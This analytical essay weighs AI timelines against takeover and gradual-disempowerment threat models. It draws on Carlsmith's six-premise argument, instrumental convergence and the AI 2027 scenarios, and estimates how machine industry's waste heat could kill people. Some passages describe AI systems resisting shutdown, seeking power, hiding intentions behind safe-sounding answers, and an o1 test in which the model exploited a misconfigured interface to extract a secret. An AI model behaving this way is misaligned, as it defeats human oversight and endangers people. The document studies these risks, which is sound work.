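The forecast dates differ partly because only some definitions include physical work. Robots have to improve before machines can do every task, whereas an AI that does research needs only computers and chips. But definitions can't explain all of the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes occupations that are mainly physical, yet its experts give a date 18 years later than the Metaculus median for a system that has to pass a robotics test.

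Cost is another difference, since AI Impacts counts a task only if machines do it more cheaply than people. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. A company may be willing to pay that for faster research, but most employers could not afford it. AI could therefore surpass people in the laboratories years before it replaced them elsewhere.

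### The case for later dates

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Marcus is right by every demanding definition in the table, but the system's successors could still meet those definitions in 2029. LeCun's claim is stronger because it implies that more of the same training won't be enough.

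The best evidence against LeCun comes from mathematics and programming. In April 2026 METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In late November thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If mathematicians confirm that the proof establishes the original statement, it will be hard to argue that language models only recombine known solutions. But a proof has a definite test of success, and METR's November results were weakest where no such test exists, so LeCun could still be right about the rest of human thinking.

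Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's hacking incidents mainly exposed poor security and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Their argument is a good reason to discount companies' announcements, but a weaker reason to discount METR's measurements, which don't depend on how a company describes its products.

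The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and explains how one could happen. Companies could expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, very quickly while it used little of their compute. Once it uses a large share, further growth depends on buying more chips. Epoch's index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

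OpenAI has since published a measure of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this measure barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. If the sharp improvement is real, companies have another source of progress when reinforcement learning slows. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little data.

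The most detailed objection, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' own records to argue that real work is messier than benchmarks and that AI does much worse at it than the popular charts imply. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on real work, the length of task at which they succeed half the time, was thus probably no more than a few hours, while METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in the spring.

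Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The record at a 50% success rate supports him less. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. That suggests a doubling time of less than seven months, unless staff had meanwhile chosen easier tasks for them. Naam's evidence justifies moving the dates later, because agents start from a lower level on real work, but if that level keeps doubling, the overtaking is delayed by only a few years.

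### How earlier forecasts fared

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen, and the period Vinge predicted runs until 2030. AI researchers' forecasts have moved steadily earlier. For machines that do every task, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives median dates of 2061 from the 2016 survey and 2059 from the 2022 one. The median fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the researchers were slow to take in the evidence.

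People who follow the field most closely have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was less than half that. He later expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher.

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, described it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile, and most of the team expected slower progress. Over the following nine months, one member moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035. In August 2026, under even the team's most aggressive model, the acceleration that METR's report implied for November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI-driven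 acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They say they haven't worked out why their model failed, so there is reason for caution about the dates they now derive from it.

These reversals make any single year doubtful, including 2027, but they also make it hard to dismiss the possibility that machines will overtake humans in the next few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says a plan should work whether or not one arrives that year.

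### What the date changes for survival

The sooner machines overtake people, the less time there is to learn how to give machines the intended aims, and the less time governments have to set up inspections, liability rules and agreements with one another. If this work takes ten years, it would be finished if machines overtake people in 2045, but not if they do so in 2028. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

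If machines overtake humans later, more companies and states will have time to catch up with the leading developers, and any one of them might build a dangerous system. Closer competition would also make it harder for the leader to delay a release for safety. The world would have more chips by then, so a late breakthrough could spread faster than an early one. But each additional year with weaker systems would give researchers more failures to study.

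An earlier overtaking date also raises the estimated chance of extinction by 2100, even if the risk per year stays the same, because people would spend more of the century alongside superior machines. Moving the date from 2060 to 2030 lengthens that period from forty years to seventy. The date doesn't determine the risk per year, which depends on the machines' goals and how much power they can take.

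## How control could pass from people to machines

Machines that think better than people in every field would still have to gain power before they could rule. They could seize it in a takeover, or people could hand it over bit by bit because machines do the work better, a process called gradual disempowerment. If the machines had good intentions, they would not seize power, but gradual disempowerment might still happen.

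### What machines need besides intelligence

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never ruled them. Among humans, power belongs mostly to groups with technology, such as states and companies. A machine that outperforms the best individual workers may still be weaker than such a group, especially if the group has its own AI systems.

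Sienicki and Sienicki name six conditions that matter in a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A system might design excellent drugs but run on an isolated computer and keep no memory between questions. It would be highly capable, but it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Even a system that meets all six conditions might not cause a catastrophe. People can also do great harm with systems that have very little autonomy.

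A machine also needs an aim that gives it a reason to take power, and the resources to do so. More computing power would let it run more copies of itself, and money would let it hire people. Carlsmith thinks that copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do. But large research or manufacturing projects need buildings and equipment that people can notice. How much a machine could achieve by hacking also depends on the defences of its time. Automated factories, laboratories and weapons would be easier for a machine to control than ones that need human workers, so the same system could be more dangerous in 2047 than in 2027 because more of the world would run without people.

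### Carlsmith's argument for a takeover

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI agents with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Such agents don't have to surpass people in every kind of thinking, so they could be built before superintelligence.

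He broke the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
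| Some agents seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that his figures were unstable. When he used low and high estimates for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

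None of these totals is a probability of extinction. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization, and people could survive one. The 5.4% in the fifth row is closer to what this report calls a takeover. It includes slow takeovers and takeovers by many competing systems, because Carlsmith doesn't assume that one machine wins or that capabilities rise suddenly.

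The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021. AI companies already build agents that plan and act for hours, and few current forecasts put the arrival of agents that outperform humans at research as late as 2070. If both premises are certain and the other figures stay the same, the chance of a takeover by 2070 rises from 5.4% to 10.4% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4). The remaining disagreement is about what aims agents will have and whether people can stop the agents that go wrong.

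Multiplying six probabilities can also mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one, and they are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This only weakly confirms the six-premise estimate, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent. He also considers the product a lower bound, since agents could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

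### Why power is useful for many different aims

Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*. For example, a machine that aims to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one that aims to sell shoes can sell more with a larger budget, but neither can do anything after people switch it off. Even a machine with a harmless aim might therefore have a reason to resist its owners.

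In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this claim mathematically. They treated power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one state, or keep running and choose among three others. If its aims rank the four states at random, the top-ranked state will be one of those three 75% of the time. If staying on gives it 99 states to choose from, the figure rises to 99%. Most possible aims therefore favour staying on. But developers don't choose aims at random, and a machine that prefers to stay on won't necessarily try to take over the world.

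Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for a takeover needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. They would have to show that agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, not just that power would help agents achieve their goals or that agents would pursue some of it. Thorstad's example is that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent that took over would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care enough about something else to outweigh the harm.

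Developers have trained AI systems that pursued unintended aims. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

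GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a model can understand human values, but weak evidence about how a more powerful agent would act. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower people would not benefit from announcing its plans. A safe system and a deceptive one might therefore give the same answer. Agents' behavior when they have real access, as in the hacking incidents of 2026, is more informative than their answers about what they would do.

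Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary cases, because it's often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's aims. A large fortune may be more useful for one aim and a seat in government for another. Tarsney finds that the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that could take over with little effort or risk to itself would have such a chance, so Thorstad's comparison with a bank robbery is less reassuring in that case, though a superintelligence that cared enough about people would still refuse to take over.

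A machine could seek control solely to stop people from interfering with its work, just as a company may buy a supplier without wanting to own suppliers for their own sake. Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't assume that machines enjoy ruling. A common objection is that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and that people want power because they evolved as social animals competing for rank. The objection correctly holds that we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it would want power, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on that inference.

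### Whether people could stop machines that seek power

An agent that tries to gain power may fail. Carlsmith thought that even if misaligned agents caused $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, people would more likely than not stop them from disempowering humanity completely. By then, people would probably have better ways to detect dangerous behaviour, and some AI systems would be helping them. A frightening failure could also lead to new laws or a worldwide ban on certain systems. Governments and companies have held back from technologies before. Several countries built much less nuclear power after major accidents, and scientists don't clone humans.

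People could fail to correct misaligned AI systems if AI capabilities rose faster than institutions could respond. They could also fail because safer systems often cost more or perform worse, a penalty researchers call an *alignment tax*. Careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until people could no longer stop it.

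Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, and he also expects people to manage the dangers of advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of LeCun and other guests in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as the systems trying to manipulate them and that block those attempts, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects new methods to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead.

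Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, said on the same podcast that people can't control superintelligence permanently. He compared the task to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. According to Koçak and colleagues, he and LeCun agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people can recover from failures.

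LeCun's defence works only if the assistants act in their users' interests. If the same training methods leave similar faults in most advanced systems, having many systems won't protect anyone. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a precarious position once nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most of the economy, even if those systems competed with one another.

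Yampolskiy sets a higher standard than survival for a century requires. If the chance of losing control were 0.1% a year, the chance over a hundred years would be about 10%. At 1% a year, it would be about 63%. To have a good chance of surviving the century, people need control to be extremely reliable, though not perfect, and to stay reliable as the machines improve.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

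*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI that automates AI research could lead to superintelligence within a few years. In the "race" ending, competition pushes developers to continue despite signs of danger, they lose control of their systems, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, developers take the time to make their systems safer and keep control of them, but very few people end up holding power, and this can't be reversed.

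Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He acknowledged that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thought a specific story could be useful even if it was unlikely. The story is useful because it shows how one decision affects the next, but its vividness shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

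MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that the scenario's "race" ending is the only realistic one and that its "slowdown" ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If that's right, slowing down briefly after the danger becomes visible would not be enough. Even the "slowdown" ending would leave most people with no say over the future.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, campaigning and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and cooperation. If machines can supply that work and cooperation, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no laws change.

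Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café serves people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If machines do the work instead, income goes to whoever owns them, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Strikes also lose force when machines can do the work, as do boycotts when consumers have less to spend.

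Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to machines. A business that has people check every decision will lose to a faster one that lets machines decide. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, but not for machines. Automation can weaken people even before the machines are ready, because students and companies stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless.

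States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore needs less from its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without answering to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. Norway is an exception, since it remained a democracy after it found oil, but it still depends on its citizens' work, whereas an automated state might not.

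Human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgement when a rule is cruel. Replacing these people with obedient machines would remove these checks, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and explain laws.

Cultures have depended on people to keep ideas alive. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if machines could preserve and spread ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. It did little damage, but users published their conversations with it, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and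 people found that even other companies' models could easily adopt the same character.

Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and use the resulting laws and attitudes to automate more. Attempts to reduce the losses in one area can also shift them to another. If machines take most jobs, a government might pay everyone a generous income. People would then depend entirely on the state, which would no longer need them. If the government also protected them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more control over what they could read and hear.

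People as a whole could lose influence this way even if no machine wanted power and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the problem of misaligned AI would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, in which people are rich but decide very little, and a more severe one, in which people struggle to get food and energy and may not survive.

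### Whether people would let it happen

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the feedback that makes things worse but omits the feedback that would slow the process. People who see their influence shrinking can organize, and societies can change course. People's beliefs about AI matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a political upheaval before any superintelligence exists. He doesn't claim to know whether such an upheaval would stop the loss of human influence or lead to a conflict that makes everything worse.

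Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice their loss of influence or manage to coordinate against it, partly because a booming economy could hide it. They also think those who resist will eventually lose to those who don't. A country that kept people in charge of its army and economy could fall behind one that automated both. They are right that good intentions in one country may not be enough, but they may underestimate what people can do while institutions still need them. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and refusing to pay tax hurts a government that needs taxpayers. Resistance is therefore most effective early, when automation is still bringing obvious benefits and fewer people see a reason to resist.

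In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might rule over people. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed the world. They use "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages, the invention of a method, the creation of useful products and their spread through society, and stresses the large gap between a capable model and a product. If each stage takes years, a laboratory breakthrough will not quickly give machines control of factories, courts and armies.

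This is a good argument against a sudden takeover, although a company could use its systems for AI research long before anyone else adopted them. It is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, which would happen through the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Electricity changed how judges and generals worked, but it couldn't do their jobs, as AI might. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI just another tool. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but machines could still end up making the decisions.

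### How people could stay in control

People could stay dominant if smarter machines remained tools. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build agents that plan and understand power, even if they could. Collections of specialized systems might do the same work, with no single system pursuing its own plans. Machines now look less likely to remain tools by default, because companies are selling agents. Governments could still restrict agents to tasks where failures are easy to contain.

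If developers do build powerful agents, they can try to control the agents' aims, their abilities and the circumstances in which they operate. For example, a company might train an agent to accept shutdown, give it only the skills it needs and monitor everything it does. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible attempts to gain power would help a great deal. But the same training could also reward an agent for hiding such attempts.

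Amadori and colleagues find that some experts expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate its rivals, while others expect humanity to lose control. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it.

But a superintelligence that obeys its operators protects everyone else only if the operators are accountable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to machines doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the machines and have institutions that can change the arrangement. These conditions can fail even when people are legally in charge. A government may have the right to switch off an automated tax office, for example, but it could hardly use that right if no official still knew how to collect taxes.

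Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own and taxing the income they generate. They expect such limits to buy time at best, because the more wealth is lost to a limit, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

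*AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from the *AI 2027* team, proposes a way to gain more time. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the changes reversible. Companies in several countries would advance slowly together, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan addresses both an AI takeover and the concentration of power, but it depends on rival governments being able to detect secret projects and willing to give up a possible lead.

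If people could neither remove a misaligned system nor risk fighting it, they might have to share power with it. Carlsmith imagines a compromise that confines the system to some part of the world's affairs and leaves people in charge of the rest. He considers this situation dire and doubts it would be stable. A system with long-term aims that had already gained power against people's wishes would have reasons to keep seeking more.

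## Why people might die once machines hold power

After a takeover, machines could act without anyone's permission, but people would die only if the machines had a reason to kill them or did something that people could not survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that almost any aim a superintelligence had would lead to one or the other.

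One argument starts with how companies make AI systems. Developers train a system until it behaves as they want, but they don't design its aims and can't reliably check them. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led them to good food until they invented junk food. Similarly, a superintelligence's aims might fit its developers' wishes during training but depart from them once it could remake the world. More matter and energy would help it pursue most such aims, and people need some of that matter and energy to live.

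Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the machine to use up the Earth for its own purposes and wipe out humanity in the process. They don't claim to be certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure covers the whole chain of events, including the takeover, but they don't specify a deadline or whether uploaded minds would count as survivors.

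Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives three possible causes of death. Machines might kill people to gain or keep power, people might die as a by-product of industrial growth, or machines might kill people because of aims that directly concern humans. The danger from each depends on how strong the machines are, since people are a greater threat to weak machines and only strong machines could build enough industry to change the planet.

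### Killing to win or keep power

A machine only slightly stronger than its human opponents has the most to gain from killing them, because it may have no other way to secure its victory. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts to take power could also kill many people. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death. But a machine might need human allies for a while, and it could lose their help by killing people.

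A machine that had taken power might kill people to stop them from building a rival. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them while they tried to avoid detection. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives some reason to expect this fear of rivals, arguing that AI systems, like people, would have reason to fear systems more capable than themselves.

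With today's methods, people need chip factories and data centers to build another superintelligence, and a ruling machine could seize these without killing everyone. Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, guesses that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is roughly right, a machine securely in power would gain almost nothing by killing people. But a machine that gave their lives no weight would still choose whichever option used fewer resources.

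A machine worried that people might build a rival would also have little reason to pursue those who couldn't, such as the inhabitants of a remote fishing village, unless it feared what their descendants might do. So this motive explains enormous death tolls better than it explains extinction.

### Death as a by-product of industry

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In his essay he suggests that machines might burn the biosphere for fuel. By his own rough figure, though, this would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and machines could do it only once. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error and considers damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger.

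Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. People use about 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) of energy a year, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre, over a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, and the planet reflects about 30% of it. It therefore absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, which is 6,000 times what people use. The number of times energy use must double before waste heat reaches a given share of absorbed sunlight is:

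doublings = log2(6,000 × share)

For a share of 1% this gives log2(60), or about 5.9 doublings. For a share of 100% it gives log2(6,000), or about 12.6.

A planet's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to radiate. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C), so if the greenhouse effect stayed the same, the warming would be:

warming = 288 × ((1 + share)^(1/4) − 1)

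| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | No noticeable global effect |
| 6 | 1% | 0.8 °C | About 2 °C once water vapour and melting ice amplify it, on top of existing warming |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C | Summer heat would probably be deadly outdoors in most places where people now live |
| 12.6 | 100% | 54 °C | The oceans would eventually evaporate |

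These figures are rough, and amplification would make the last two rows worse. The oceans would delay the warming, but not for long at the highest level. Heat equal to all absorbed sunlight could warm the top 70 metres of the oceans by one degree about every ten days. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) also concludes from simple models that a planet like Earth would eventually lose its liquid water if its energy use kept growing exponentially.

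Six doublings would cause great harm but would not come close to killing everyone. People could survive ten in cooled shelters, if they had the energy to run the shelters and the machines left them alone. At some point beyond ten, waste heat would cause extinction unless the machines provided a refuge.

How much the planet heats up also depends on the source of the energy. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, but they compete with crops and forests for light. Fusion plants, or power beamed down from space, could add much more heat because they aren't limited by the sunlight that reaches the ground. Machines might avoid overheating the planet, since computers are harder to cool when it's hot. They could also shade the Earth or move industry elsewhere. But they don't need harvests or breathable air, so they could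 probably tolerate a much wider range of conditions than people can.

### How fast machine industry could grow

At today's pace, dangerous waste heat is centuries away, but *The industrial explosion* considers what would happen if robot factories built more and better robot factories, which then did the same. It argues that we should expect this because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and let everyone live in great comfort. People might therefore start the expansion themselves, and machines that later took power would take over the factories.

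| Time for energy use to double | Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth a year, roughly today's pace) | After about 210 years | After about 440 years |
| 10 years | After 59 years | After 126 years |
| 1 year | After 6 years | After 13 years |
| 1 month | After 6 months | After 13 months |

Nobody knows which row is right for an economy without human workers. Some living things double in number within hours, so physics allows very fast copying, but they are far simpler to make than a chip factory. Mines, power plants and chip factories now take years to build. Critics of Soares's essay reply that real growth flattens out as materials, energy or cooling run short. Growth must flatten at some point, but people have raised their energy use about thirtyfold since 1800, or five doublings, and no obvious physical barrier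 prevents another ten.

The doubling time also determines how much warning people would get. Going from 1% to 17% takes about four doublings, which is four years if each doubling takes a year and four months if each takes a month. After a takeover, though, people could no longer stop the growth, so they could use the warning only to prepare shelters or plead with the machines.

### Why machines might not just leave for space

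Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that machines could take the resources of both space and the Earth, so the vastly greater supply in space wouldn't necessarily lead them to leave people in peace. He imagines them building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures the Sun's whole output. Leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of that output, which is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Yudkowsky's point is that the machines could easily spare the sunlight but wouldn't thereby have a reason to, just as the man has no reason to hand over $77 merely because he can afford it.

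How much sunlight the collectors would miss depends on their design. Because the Earth moves around the Sun, a permanent gap would have to be a ring covering about 4 × 10^−5 of the sphere, roughly 100,000 times the area of the hole. Collectors that turned aside as the Earth passed could bring the loss back down. Either way, somebody would have to plan for the Earth's sunlight and maintain the arrangement.

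The machines would also start out on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their supplement, that even a machine that wanted only a few solar systems would find it easiest to begin by extracting the Earth's resources. This is less convincing if a small factory sent to the Moon or an asteroid could build everything else. The machine could then leave the Earth almost untouched, unless it was in a hurry, in which case it would use the Earth and the asteroids at the same time.

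Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from machines that don't care about them. But it also shows how little caring might be enough. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Christiano therefore objects that a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources at stake. Soares answers that making a machine care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right aims.

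### Whether machines would want to grow

An AI whose wants could all be met with one power station would not need the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some wants can be satisfied, such as a diver's want for oxygen, but they expect a superintelligence to have many wants, and just one that is never fully satisfied is enough to make more resources useful. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use more energy to check the colour and stop anyone from repainting the car.

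This argument assumes that nothing else the machine wants gives it a reason to stop growing. People rarely spend all their savings on becoming slightly more certain of something, because they want other things too. Likewise, a machine with one insatiable aim might stop growing if it also disliked killing or disturbing the world.

Commercial pressure favours persistent machines. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer system that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the system and had it print the secret it was supposed to steal. The test shows that training can produce persistence on a task with a definite end, but it provides little evidence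 about whether a machine would keep expanding after finishing its task.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort. Salib's argument, by contrast, suggests that a cautious machine might be afraid to build a more capable successor. It could still build more factories, so this fear would slow industrial growth only where growth depended on smarter machines.

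Some unintended aims might take few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI might aim only to have its behaviour rewarded. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying such aims, but warns that these systems would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. If several machines shared power, a single machine that aimed to expand could start doing so unless the others stopped it.

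### A race in which no machine can afford restraint

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two equally large machine economies each double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. If the two then divide the available resources in proportion to size, the share of the one that paused falls from a half to a third, because its rival is now twice as large. Greenblatt estimates that a machine with no rivals would lose less than a billionth of the resources by the same delay. Competition could therefore deter even a machine that cared somewhat about people from protecting them.

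For this to happen, the machines have to be close competitors and fail to make a deal. They could, for example, agree to pause for a month, and neither would lose ground. Soares doubts that the contest would last long, because he expects one machine to gain a decisive advantage quickly. Cooperation would not reassure him either, since the machines could divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, he and Yudkowsky argue that a thousand machines with a thousand strange aims are no safer than one. They concede that if one in ten cared about people in the right way, those machines might strike a deal on humanity's behalf, but they think developers are nowhere near achieving even that.

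### Aims that concern people

AI systems learn from human writing and human approval, so they might end up with aims that involve people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how such aims could go wrong. A machine might keep people but edit them to suit its tastes, or copy their brains into a simulation to save space. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. These cases illustrate that many kinds of caring would be bad for people, but Yudkowsky and Soares still expect that the machine would not care about people at all.

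Greenblatt counts a person as dead if a machine changes them, without their informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences. He also counts an uploaded person as dead if they would object to the upload on reflection. By his definition, humanity could be extinct even if billions of these altered people were alive and happy.

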